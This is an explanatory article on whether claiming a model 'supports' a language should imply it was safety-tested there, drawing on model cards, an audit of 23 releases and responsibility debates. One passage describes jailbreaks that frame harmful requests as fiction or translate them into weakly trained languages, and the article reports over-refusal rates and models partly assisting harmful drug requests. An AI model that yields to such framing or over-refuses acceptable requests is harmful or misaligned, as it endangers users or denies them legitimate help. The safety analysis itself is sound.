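# What claiming that a model supports a language should imply about its safety testing

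## What developers mean by language support and what they report testing

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to answer questions, write, translate and hold a conversation. The companies that build these models usually make a public claim of language support, stating which languages people can use the model in, or at least how many. They usually also publish a model card (some call it a system card), which describes the model's abilities, the tests its makers ran and its known limits. Some of those tests concern safety, such as whether the model will help a person who asks how to poison somebody.

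Developers often test a model's safety in a very different set of languages from those they claim it supports. Gemma 3 is a family of small models that Google released in 2025 for anyone to download. In the model card, Google claims "multilingual support in over 140 languages" but lists as a limitation that its safety evaluations "included only English language prompts". People who use Gemma 3 in any other supported language therefore have no published result on how it responds to dangerous requests in that language.

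Google's statements are consistent because "support" can describe both a language that appeared somewhere in the training text and one in which a team spent months testing the model. Knowing how a model comes to handle many languages helps show which of these a developer might mean.

### How a model picks up its languages

Developers build a model in stages, of which the first and by far the largest is pretraining. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to improve its predictions. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, on 14 trillion tokens.

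Most of a model's training text comes from the web, where people write in many languages. The model learns to predict Portuguese pages along with English ones, using the same parameters, so developers don't have to teach it Portuguese separately. Because the languages share parameters, something the model learned from English text can show up in its answers in Bengali, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models appeared to use English as an intermediate step, because their internal representations of meaning were closer to English than to other languages, whatever the input language.

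Models do not work equally well in all the languages they support. A language's resource level is the amount of text and labelled data that exists for it, which is high for French and low for Hausa. Researchers often measure it by the language's share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and call a language low-resource if its share is below 0.1%. Others use a 2020 scale by Joshi and colleagues, which sorts languages into six classes from "Left-Behinds" (level 0) to "Winners" (level 5).

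Whether a language counts as low-resource depends on the measure. Swahili is clearly low-resource by its share of Common Crawl. Yet Uppadhyay and colleagues, who counted how many test datasets include each language, put Swahili in a small group of "high-resource languages" with Hindi, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, each of which appears in 19 or more datasets. Both descriptions are defensible, because Swahili has little web text but gets a lot of attention from people who build tests. So a developer who reports good results "in low-resource languages such as Swahili" may be reporting on one of the most heavily tested languages in the field, and those results may be weak evidence of how well the model performs in Hausa.

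### What safety training adds

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because its training text from the web includes lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers until it behaves like an assistant. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and handle sensitive ones well. Developers pair requests, such as one for a way to stalk a former partner, with good responses for the model to learn from, or they have graders rate the model's answers and reward the safe ones.

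A refusal is the simplest good response, but often not the best one. A person who writes about wanting to die needs something other than "I can't help with that". Anthropic trains its Claude models to answer such messages with care and to point the person towards helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family. When it tests harmful requests, Anthropic therefore reports a harmless response rate, which is the share of those requests where the model's answer did not assist the harm. Flat refusals and safe redirections both count as successes.

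A model could score 100% on that rate by refusing every request, but it would be useless. Developers who want an accurate picture also measure over-refusal, which is declining an acceptable request, such as a general question about how clinicians treat eating disorders. Judging safety in a given language requires both rates for that language. A model that understands little Yoruba might do badly on either, since it could miss the danger in a harmful request or refuse a harmless one because of a single alarming word.

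Some users try to get around safety training with jailbreaks, which are requests phrased so that the model gives help it was trained to refuse. A common method is to present the request as fiction. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes one attempt, in which a user asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call because it would work just as well outside the novel. Translating a harmful request into another language can also work as a jailbreak if the safety training is weaker in that language.

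Many products also use a guard model, a separate classifier that screens requests or answers. Published safety figures often leave it out. Anthropic ran the safety tests for Fable 5.1 without the real-time probes and monitoring that it applies in its products, and Google tested Gemma 3 "without safety filters". These figures describe the model alone, so a product may be safer than they indicate. How much safer may depend on the language, since a guard model has to recognize a harmful request before it can block it. An open-weight model like Gemma 3, whose parameters anyone can download and run, has no guard model unless the person running it adds one.

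### Five things "supported" can mean

In its loosest sense, "supported" means that the language was present in the training data. Google seems to use the word this way for Gemma 3. It claims support for over 140 languages, and the model card gives the same figure for the languages in the training dataset. If the claim rests on that count, users can conclude only that the training data included some text in each language. The card does not break the data down by language, so one language could have supplied a large part of the 14 trillion tokens and another a few thousand pages.

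Calling a language "usable in practice" is a stronger claim. It means that a person can write to the model in the language and get back a fluent, relevant answer. Anthropic makes roughly this claim in *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for people who build software on Claude. There, Anthropic says that the model takes in and produces text in "most world languages" that use standard Unicode characters. Unicode assigns a number to each character in nearly every writing system in use, so the condition excludes very little. The page doesn't list all the languages or give a total. Anthropic also advises developers to submit text in the language's own script instead of a transliteration, which narrows the claim. Many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters on their phones, and the language support may be less useful to them than the claim suggests.

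A developer can also mean that it has scored the model in the language on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. One widely used benchmark is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. A score is more specific than an assurance that the model is "usable" in a language, and it can be low. Google reports 75.1% for the largest Gemma 3 model on a shortened version, Global-MMLU-Lite, and 34.2% for the one with a billion parameters. Guessing at random among four options would give 25%. The pretrained version of the one-billion-parameter model got about 2% right on a set of school mathematics problems in several languages.

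The model card has only English-language benchmarks for the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 270 million parameters, but Google claims support for 140 languages for Gemma 3 as a whole. In the sentence that makes this claim, Google also says the models can take in 128,000 tokens at once. Further down the card, it corrects the token figure to 32,000 for the two smallest sizes, but it does not correct the language claim by size. Readers also cannot look up a particular language, because each multilingual score is a single figure for a whole test.

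A supported language may also be one the developer tuned the model for, by collecting instructions and good answers in that language for the later stage of training. A model could be pretrained on a vast amount of Polish without ever being trained on an example of an assistant refusing a dangerous request in Polish. In the Gemma 3 card, Google describes the languages of the training text in general but does not specify which ones it used to train the models to follow instructions.

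Finally, "supported" can mean that the developer tested the model's safety by giving it harmful requests in the language and checking its responses. Few developers use the word this strictly, but Meta has reserved it in its Llama model cards for languages that met its thresholds for safety and helpfulness.

A language can have any one of the five kinds of support without the next, and a language included in safety testing may lack some of the others. Yoruba has a published ability score for Claude but was not among the languages in the safety test for Fable 5.1. Russian was in that test but has no published ability score for Claude. Readers therefore learn little from a bare count of supported languages.

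Uppadhyay and colleagues would ask for more than any of the five. In their view, supporting a language requires evidence that the system works in ways that are meaningful to its users in their own linguistic and cultural context, and translated prompts and a score are not enough. Hardly any developer could claim this today for more than a few languages, so the definition works better as a goal than as a description of what "support" now means.

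### What 23 releases disclosed

Uppadhyay and colleagues at Microsoft Research India checked whether Google's gap between claimed language support and reported testing was unusual. They reviewed the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Fifteen were open-weight. The other eight were closed, meaning that people can use them only through services run by the developer or its partners.

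The team gave each release one point for each of five things the developer had done: disclosing the mix of languages in the training data, reporting any multilingual benchmark, listing the languages it tested in, naming a technique for detecting contamination, and reporting the results of that technique. Contamination happens when test questions have leaked into the training data, so the model may have memorised the answers. It is a particular problem in multilingual testing because a model that has seen the English version of a test can do suspiciously well on the translation.

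The average score was 1.87 out of 5. Open-weight models averaged 2.47 and closed models 0.75. Developers reported no multilingual benchmark results for more than a third of the releases, and they reported testing for contamination for only three, all open-weight.

The list of tested languages is the most useful of the five items for checking a claim of support, because without it nobody can match the tests to the claim. About 73% of the open-weight releases had such a list, compared with one of the eight closed models (12%). Similarly, 60% of the open-weight releases disclosed their training mix, while none of the closed models did.

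Developers that tested ability in several languages rarely used the same tests. The three most popular multilingual datasets each appeared in only 4 of the 23 reports. Sarvam, an Indian developer, trained its model on 22 Indian languages, but its published evaluation centres on one new dataset, with answers scored by a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output). The evaluation may be good, but its results are very hard for an outsider to compare with any others.

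The team counted multilingual safety results separately from the five items and found them in fewer releases than any kind of ability testing. Four of the 23 releases came with such results: Tiny Aya and Command A, both from the Canadian company Cohere, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from Anthropic. For the other 19, the developer either tested safety only in English or did not report safety tests.

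In fairness to Google, those last two cases differ. A careful user in Jakarta can work out that nobody has published a check of the model in Indonesian if its card discloses English-only testing, but not if the card has no safety section.

The count also depends on what an auditor accepts as a result. Google's 2025 cards for Gemini, its main family of closed models, had a line for multilingual safety that gave the change since the previous model but named no languages. An auditor who accepted that line would credit Google with multilingual safety testing, even though it doesn't show whether the model is safe in Tamil. Because the audit records only yes or no, a developer that tested harmful requests in two languages would also count as much as one that tested in seventy. The sample is ageing too, as Anthropic, for one, has released several models since Claude 4.6. Even if the true figure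 were six or seven out of 23, most developers would still be claiming to support many languages while publishing safety results for one or none.

Openness about languages and safety testing are different things. Closed models did much worse than open-weight ones on the five items, but proportionally they did slightly better on safety. Two of the eight closed models are among the four, compared with two of the fifteen open-weight models, although these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

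### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic publishes enough to compare its claims with its tests for each language. Its documentation gives ability scores on Global-MMLU for 15 languages, and its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the languages used in its main safety test.

Anthropic reports each model's ability scores as a percentage of its English result. For Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model in the table, the scores run from 99.8% in Spanish down to 98.5% in Yoruba. For Haiku 5.5, the smallest and cheapest, they run from 98.1% to 87.0%, so in Yoruba it gets 87 questions right for every 100 it gets right in English. Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. That is about as large as Fable 5.2's gap between English and Yoruba, so differences of a few tenths near the top mean little.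 On this kind of test, the best current model is nearly as good in Yoruba as in English and the cheapest is noticeably worse in Yoruba, but a claim that "Claude" supports the language covers both.

The safety test covered a different list of languages. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, across 16 policy areas. Each request was sent with no conversation before it. Anthropic also sent acceptable requests in the same languages and policy areas to measure over-refusal.

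Of the 15 languages with an ability score, six are also in the safety test and nine are missing from it: Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Indonesian, German, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The two lists date from slightly different times. The ability table includes Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026), while the safety list comes from the version before it.

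The nine missing languages include Spanish and German, and a reader might reasonably guess that a model that is safe in French and English is safe in those as well. That guess is harder to justify for Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, the three lowest-scoring languages for all four models in the ability table. On Haiku 5.5, they score 95.4%, 94.0% and 87.0%, while the six languages that appear on both lists all score at least 96.6%. So among the languages for which Anthropic publishes ability scores, this test left out the ones in which its models are weakest. The models may still be safe in Yoruba, but the published evidence comes from languages in which they are more capable.

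Anthropic reports each safety result for two versions of the model, which are described in its *Transparency Hub* (2026), a set of plain-language summaries. The first has no added instructions and is what outside developers get through the API, the service they use to build Claude into their own products. The second runs on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, and follows standing instructions called a system prompt. Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% through the API and 99.53% on claude.ai, so it failed on about one harmful request in 19 through the API and one in 213 on claude.ai. Its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refused, was 0% through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai.

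These are good numbers, and they cover all seven languages at once. Anthropic does not break them down by language alongside the pooled result, and a short calculation shows how much a pooled rate can leave open. Suppose the test has the same number of requests in each of the seven languages. The overall failure rate through the API is 5.33%. If every failure happened in one language, the failure rate there would be seven times as high:

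7 × 5.33% ≈ 37.3%

The harmless response rate in that language would then be about 63%, with a perfect score in the other six, and the pooled figure would still be 94.67%. If one language had a smaller share of the requests, its rate could be even lower. On claude.ai, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about 96.7% for any one language, which is much more comforting.

The 63% is a limit, and there is no sign that Fable 5.1 comes near it. Anthropic's account links the failures to subject matter. Fable 5.1 did somewhat worse through the API than the company's previous release, Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%. Anthropic traces most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The typical failure was partial. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection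 safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and counted many as failures because they contained procedural detail, even though they actively discouraged drug use. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 similarly reports a slightly lower rate than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances.

Even if topic explains the failures, the rate could still differ by language, because the drug failures could be concentrated in one or two languages. Anthropic's margin of error, plus or minus 0.73 percentage points, applies to the pooled rate and doesn't show how much the seven languages differ.

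Pooling the languages loses no information about over-refusal through the API, because a total of zero means zero in every language. On this set of requests, Fable 5.1 refused no more often in Hindi or Korean than in English. A sceptic would most want to see the harmless response rate by language, and the pooled figure doesn't show that.

Anthropic also tests longer conversations, in which a Claude model plays a user who tries step by step to steer the tested model towards something harmful. Some of the weaker results come from these tests. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations through the API and 94% on claude.ai, with a margin of 14 points on the first figure. When Anthropic describes how it builds these conversations, it does not say which languages they are in. The seven-language list covers the single requests, and it would be a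 mistake to apply it to the rest of the safety chapter.

The difference between the API and claude.ai also affects who has to do the testing. A small software company in Lagos that builds a Yoruba health assistant on the API gets the model without Anthropic's system prompt and has to write its own. Anthropic advises such customers to "test with any languages relevant to your specific use cases". This is sensible advice for judging whether answers read well, but it also leaves the company responsible for safety testing, which requires harmful test requests in Yoruba, people who can judge the answers, and some idea of which harms to look for.

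### Other developers

The table compares these two companies with others from the audit. The entries for Cohere, OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot AI (the Chinese company behind Kimi) are based on what Uppadhyay and colleagues recorded for releases between 2024 and 2026. The same companies may report more for newer models.

| Developer and model | What is on record about languages | Safety results beyond English |
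|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemma 3 (2025) | Claims support for over 140 | None: English prompts only |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Claims that Claude works in most world languages | Seven languages including English, in one pooled figure |
| Cohere, Tiny Aya (February 2026) | Ability tests across the Aya family cover 23 to 70 languages | Yes |
| Cohere, Command-R+ (2024) | Little multilingual testing reported | None |
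| Cohere, Command A (2025) | Not detailed in the audit's published findings | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT (2024–2026) | Little multilingual testing reported | None |
| Mistral, Mistral 3 (2025) | Little multilingual testing reported | None |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Its makers call it "very English centric" | None |

Cohere's three rows suggest that a developer's practice can change quickly. The company published little multilingual testing of any kind with Command-R+, but a year later it reported multilingual safety results with Command A. Uppadhyay and colleagues single out the Aya models as the best example of openness in their sample. Languages are the selling point of those models, which probably encourages openness because customers who choose a model for its Indonesian will ask about that language.

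Moonshot AI has published no safety results for Kimi K2.5 in languages other than English, but it has also told users to expect a model centred on English. Its claims therefore match its published testing more closely than Google's do for Gemma 3. Google lists 140 languages on the Gemma 3 model card but reports safety testing only in English. A developer can close such a gap by testing in more languages or by claiming to support fewer.

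## The view that support is a statement about ability

On one view, Google has no gap to close. A list of supported languages is a statement about where a model is useful. Its safety in each language is a separate matter, which the developer can report elsewhere or leave to others to find out. Someone who holds this view may care a great deal about safety in Hausa but doesn't think a developer who lists Hausa has promised anything about it.

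Hardly anyone defends the view in those words, but it is mostly implicit in how developers work. According to the position paper *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026), even when a company invests in multilingual ability, safety work in other languages "often follows later and is thinner", with more translated data, fewer raters and less red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). That may only mean the company was short of time or money.

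The closest thing to an open statement of this view is in the model card for Microsoft's *Phi-4-mini-instruct*, a small open-weight model from February 2025. Microsoft writes that making models available in more languages is important, concedes that this one has the usual problems of multilingual releases, and adds that developers, meaning people who build products on the model, "will be better positioned to test" for gaps in their own linguistic and cultural context. But Microsoft does not treat its list of languages as purely a matter of ability, since its red team attacked the model in eight of the 23 listed. It red-teamed the original Phi-3 models only in English, according to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), and added Chinese, Spanish and Dutch when it released a version with multilingual abilities.

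Parts of the view do have open defenders, though most of them were writing about AI products in general.

### How people read a list

When a phone maker lists Nepali among its keyboard languages, buyers expect to be able to type in Nepali. People who see Nepali on a model's list will likewise expect the model to understand Nepali and write it well. Anthropic encourages that reading by presenting language support entirely through ability scores. If the developer also states plainly what it has not tested, it seems to have misled nobody.

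Critics of current practice accept part of this view. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, found reports of multilingual safety work for only five of 20 widely multilingual models. They call for a disclaimer where a developer has done no safety training for a language. A developer could add that disclaimer and still list the language as supported.

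The difficulty is that people are likely to infer safety from fluency. A nurse who speaks French and Wolof is as careful in one language as in the other, and people who learn that a model is fluent in Wolof will probably assume the same of the model. They may be wrong, since Microsoft warned in the Phi-3 paper that safety training in English might not carry over as well to other languages. Many readers don't realise they are making this assumption, and a note on the model's limits can't correct it if they never see the note.

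Google's note that testing was only in English is easy to miss. The page for the smallest Gemma 3 model, *gemma-3-270m*, gives the figure of 140 languages in its opening description. The note comes much later, as the last sentence of a paragraph on evaluation results. A separate list of limitations below that has five headings and does not repeat the note. One heading concerns language, but its entry is about sarcasm and figurative speech. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, counted nearly 1.4 million downloads in a month, but it is not known how many of those users read the note.

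Those who did were probably software developers. A woman using a health chatbot in Kano may not know which model it runs on, let alone which languages the model's maker tested. A note in a model card can reach her only if the company that built the chatbot reads it and passes it on.

Google could easily fix the first half of this problem. It already requires people to accept a licence before they download Gemma from Hugging Face, so it could put the sentence about safety testing there. It could also put it next to the number of languages, as in "over 140 languages, safety tested in English". The argument from ordinary reading is fairly strong if the two facts appear together, but much weaker if one is at the top of the page and the other is hard to find.

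### Who should do the testing

The best argument for the view is that safety is a property of the finished product. The deployer, a business that builds a product on someone else's model, decides who the users are, what instructions the model follows and which filters surround it. A Yoruba app that answers questions about cassava farming and an open-ended Yoruba companion app for teenagers could run on the same model and carry very different risks. The gap between Claude Fable 5.1's failure rates through the API and on claude.ai shows how much these choices can matter. Anthropic also advises deployers to measure output quality in "each language you support", which implies that deployers make their own claims of support.

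Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their argument is general, and they do not discuss languages. One of their examples is phishing. A phishing email can be an ordinary message with a link to a malicious page, and the model that writes the message never sees the page. To refuse every such request, the model would have to refuse to write emails.

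The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, goes further and argues that oversight should focus on the operators of AI systems rather than their developers. NTIA's *Ensure accountability across the AI lifecycle and value chain*, the US government report that quotes it, favours sharing responsibility according to each party's role. But the report grants that developers can't identify every risk before deployment, and that deployers may retrain a model in ways that make it safer or more dangerous.

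Deployers may also know things that developers don't. When Microsoft's red team attacked Phi-4-mini, the model resisted jailbreaks across the languages tested, but it could still give harmful answers to prompts that drew on local culture. A company in Kathmandu is more likely to think of such prompts in Nepali than a team at Microsoft's headquarters.

However, the argument from context fits differences between languages badly. Suppose a product refuses a request in English and grants the same request in Yoruba. The users, the instructions and the purpose are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how well the model or its filters handle Yoruba. An industry brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), recommends testing the model and the product separately for this reason, because otherwise nobody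 can tell which of them failed. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim mainly to misuse. They think it makes sense to study models when the worry is bad medical or legal advice. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting.

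One reasonable approach is to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The essay *Responsibility follows control* assigns training and release to the model developer, permissions and deployment to the product builder, and deliberate misuse to the user. Under that division, the developer is responsible for weak safety training in Yoruba. The product builder can add a filter or improve the system prompt, but it did not choose what went into the safety training and usually can't find out.

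Many deployers would also struggle to do the tests. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 people who build software on existing models and surveyed another 86. Of those surveyed, 83% agreed that a lack of staff was a challenge in handling safety, and 74% agreed that a lack of money and time was. Poor documentation of models and datasets tied with the staff shortage for the highest score. One interviewee's team tested a model by picking some questions at random and checking whether the answers were safe. Eight of the 18 interviewees relied on the companies behind the models to have followed good safety practice.

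That study was not about languages, and a small firm in Nigeria or Nepal probably faces greater difficulties. According to *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee et al., 2026), many practitioners in the Global South use off-the-shelf models with safety filters designed in English, and have little computing power or labelled data of their own.

Such a firm could still run a small test of its own. For the multilingual version of Phi-3, Microsoft had fluent speakers translate a set of prompts and judge the answers by hand. A firm in Lagos could do the same for its own subject with a few Yoruba-speaking colleagues and perhaps a week of work. This would catch gross failures but not rare ones. If the model handled 100 harmful requests without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Every other firm building a Yoruba product on the same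 model would have to repeat the test, whereas the developer could do it once and publish the result.

Developers might also do less safety work if they expect deployers to do it. Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a colleague modeled this possibility mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In their model, a general-purpose developer and a deployer each choose how much to invest in safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. If the regulator sets a weak minimum for the deployer alone, no higher than the level the firms would have reached anyway, the deployer complies, but the developer may cut its own investment by more than the deployer adds. The product then ends up less safe than it would have been with no rule. In an example with one developer and three deployers in different fields, this happened in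 two of the fields.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, one of the researchers compares such a rule to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while asking nothing of their suppliers. Well-chosen minimum safety requirements for both firms avoided the problem, and in some settings left both better off. These results come from an idealised game about regulation, and there is no evidence yet that developers have cut multilingual testing for this reason. But a convention that language testing is the deployer's job would give developers the same incentive to cut it.

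Developers have accepted some of the work, at least on paper. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the voluntary commitments launched at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 call on model providers themselves to run multilingual evaluations. The deployer still has to test its product, because nobody else can, but it could do so far better if it knew how the underlying model behaved in the language.

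### What smaller languages could lose

If developers had to test safety before listing a language, speakers of smaller languages would probably wait longest for theirs to be listed. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin et al., 2025) describes a shortage of data and annotators for many languages, and says that in Africa and Southeast Asia even evaluating existing models is a "huge resource challenge". Experts in the most dangerous subjects are even scarcer. Testing whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon in Amharic requires someone who knows both biology and Amharic, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that native fluency alone is not enough.

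Suppose a proper safety test costs $100,000 per language. A large developer might earn that back quickly in French but never in Maithili, which millions of people speak in Nepal and northern India. The cheapest way to follow the rule would be to test French and drop Maithili from its list of supported languages. A school in Nepal would then lose an indication that the model might be useful to its pupils, and the developer would have less reason to improve the model's Maithili.

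Some safety measures make models worse for the people they are supposed to protect. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) gives two examples of defences against jailbreaks in languages other than English: telling the model to "think in English", and having it generate its own training data in low-resource languages. Both can make the model less useful in languages other than English. A developer under pressure to pass a safety test in Maithili might choose one of these defences and end up with a safer model that handles Maithili poorly.

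Despite the scarcity, Peppin and colleagues want developers to disclose which languages a model covers and to report safety results for each. They also warn that models can accidentally harm ordinary users who aren't looking for a jailbreak. Banerjee and colleagues add that when safety measures fail in smaller languages, the harm falls disproportionately on already marginalised communities. Speakers of these languages thus have the most to lose from both a strict rule on listing and untested models.

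The access argument is therefore a good reason not to make testing a condition of listing a language, but it gives developers little reason to keep quiet about what they have tested. A developer that lacks the data and experts to test its model in Maithili can still say that it has not done so.

Governments could also share the cost with developers and small deployers. The Frontier Model Forum calls government AI safety institutes natural partners for this work because they can bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities. It cites a joint test led by Singapore's institute in which Kenya took part. The participants it names do not include Nigeria or Nepal, so for now a deployer in either country may have no such institute to turn to.

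### Languages left off the list

A model will still answer in Indonesian after its developer removes Indonesian from its list of supported languages. Peppin and colleagues call what counts as a supported language "a nuanced question", and note that people use Mistral's models heavily in languages beyond the few the company claims to support. Yong and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which others adapted for Indonesian even though Meta's safety tests had not covered that language.

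Defenders of the ability view conclude from this that a stricter meaning of "supported" would achieve little. Developers would publish shorter lists, the same people would use the same models in the same languages, and they would know less about how well those models worked.

A short list of supported languages is more useful than that suggests. A company choosing a model for an Indonesian product will notice if Indonesian is missing, and will have reason to ask why before it builds anything. It can then decide whether to test the model or go ahead regardless, but it has had a warning that it would not get from the 140 languages claimed for Gemma. The developer could still show how well the model handles Indonesian by publishing its scores, and state separately that it has not tested safety in the language.

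The argument also has a consequence its defenders may not want. If people will use a model in Indonesian whether or not the language is listed as supported, they can also be harmed that way in either case. A developer that knows this can't use the language's absence from the list to excuse never having checked the model's safety in Indonesian.

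## The view that a listed language should be one tested for safety

In July 2024, Meta gave the word "supported" a much narrower meaning than Google later gave it for Gemma 3. Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models, was trained on text in many languages, but its model card lists only eight as supported: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Meta warns that the models may also produce text in languages that do not meet its "performance thresholds for safety and helpfulness". It puts use in unlisted languages out of scope, in the same paragraph as illegal use, and strongly discourages developers from building chat products in them without further training and system controls. A developer may still adapt Llama 3.1 to Indonesian, but is then responsible for its safety.

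Meta's card is the clearest precedent for the view that a developer should list a language only if it has tested the model's safety in that language. Under this rule, Google, which reported testing Gemma 3's safety only in English, would have to test well over a hundred more languages or shorten its list.

### What Meta did for its eight languages

Meta's researchers found that what a model learned about safety in English did not readily carry over to other languages, so they collected safety training data for each language. The data included harmful requests and borderline requests that look worse than they are, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. The team kept adding both kinds while tracking how often the model broke Meta's safety policy and how often it refused an acceptable request.

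Meta tested each supported language with more than 4,000 prompts, including both single messages and longer conversations. Native speakers wrote prompts for each language, and Meta sometimes added translations from its English set. When run with Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model for the same eight languages, the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, was at least as safe as two competing systems in every supported language. According to Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), the company scaled up its evaluations and safety measures to match the languages it added.

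Protection varied between languages even though every language was tested. Llama Guard 3 cut the largest model's policy violations by 86% in English, 71% in Hindi, 51% in Thai and 48% in Italian. Each figure is relative to the model's violation rate in that language without the guard, so Italian may have started from a lower rate and ended up just as safe. The guard also increased refusals of acceptable requests, which roughly doubled in English and rose by 62% in Hindi and 27% in Spanish.

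Meta published its safety comparison by language only for the largest model. The model card lists the same eight languages for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta's researchers had found that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety examples in its training to become comparably safe. Someone who runs that model in Thai has Meta's statement that Thai met the thresholds, but no published result.

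Meta also didn't say in the card what the thresholds were. The card's ability scores allow a rough guess at the one for helpfulness. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the smallest model scored 50.3% in Thai and 50.9% in Hindi, compared with 60.6% to 62.5% in the other five non-English languages. If Meta applied one MMLU threshold to all three model sizes, that threshold was no higher than 50.3%, but Meta may have used a different test.

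Such a guess is not possible for safety. Meta ran the comparison on its own private test set and withheld the competitors' names because outsiders could not reproduce the figures. Being at least as safe as two competitors is also a relative standard, so a model could meet it and still handle Thai badly if both competitors did.

### From eight languages to no list

For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta (2025) added Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese to the list, bringing it to twelve languages. The pretraining data contained 200 languages. Unlisted languages stayed out of scope, and *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, in Microsoft's model catalogue for business customers, repeats that limit. But Meta dropped the sentence about thresholds and the one discouraging use in other languages, so a reader of the Llama 4 card can no longer tell whether Tagalog is listed because it passed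 a safety test. Meta also replaced the table of ability scores by language with averages over several languages.

The list of twelve languages applies to text. Meta says on its developer page, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, that Llama 4 understands images only in English. A person who photographs a medicine label and asks about it in Tagalog is therefore using a listed language in a way Meta does not support.

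Meta's next model family, Muse, moved further away from the 2024 practice. Muse Spark is a closed model that powers Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, covers safety tests in "buckets of languages" chosen because people use them most on Meta's services. The assistant's violation rates for the report's two example harms, violent crime and suicide or self-harm, were below the "required thresholds" in every language tested. Meta's account of these tests doesn't name the languages or give the thresholds. So Meta still seems to hold each tested language to a minimum safety standard, but outsiders can't look up whether Tagalog was tested.

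Meta opened Muse Spark to outside developers in July 2026 with version 1.1. The accompanying *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) has no separate section on content safety like the one published in April. Meta's *Models* page gives the input types and maximum text length for each available version but does not list languages.

Meta came close to Google's practice with Gemma when it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, in August 2026. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta advertises training data from more than 100 languages. It doesn't list any as supported, and it no longer puts any out of scope. Under limitations, Meta says that it did not evaluate the model in all of those languages and that performance may be worse outside "the strongly supported set", which it does not name. It tells developers to run their own safety tests in the languages they plan to use.

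### What a claim of support implies

People probably infer safety from fluency, so someone who learns that a model supports Hindi will probably expect it to refuse to help a stalker in Hindi as it does in English. A developer that has tested safety only in English has no evidence for that expectation, even though its claim of support helped create it. On this argument, the developer should either test the model's safety in Hindi or correct that expectation.

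American consumer law deals with impressions of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about the product. Even a literally true statement can be deceptive if it leads people to expect something and the seller leaves out the fact that would correct that expectation.

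Parts of the policy apply well to language claims. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so it would judge a Hindi advertisement for a chatbot by how a reasonable Hindi speaker would understand it. The FTC presumes that claims about safety are material. It also warns that accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, which would be a problem for pages like Google's for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

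A model's developer would have two decent defences. The first is that most readers of a model card are software developers, who can fairly be expected to read the limitations, and the FTC takes account of a professional audience's knowledge. The second is that "supports Hindi" may not imply anything about safety. Where an implied claim isn't obvious from the wording, the FTC may want evidence of how consumers understand it, such as a survey. Without that evidence, the argument that listing a language implies safety testing rests on a plausible guess about what people assume.

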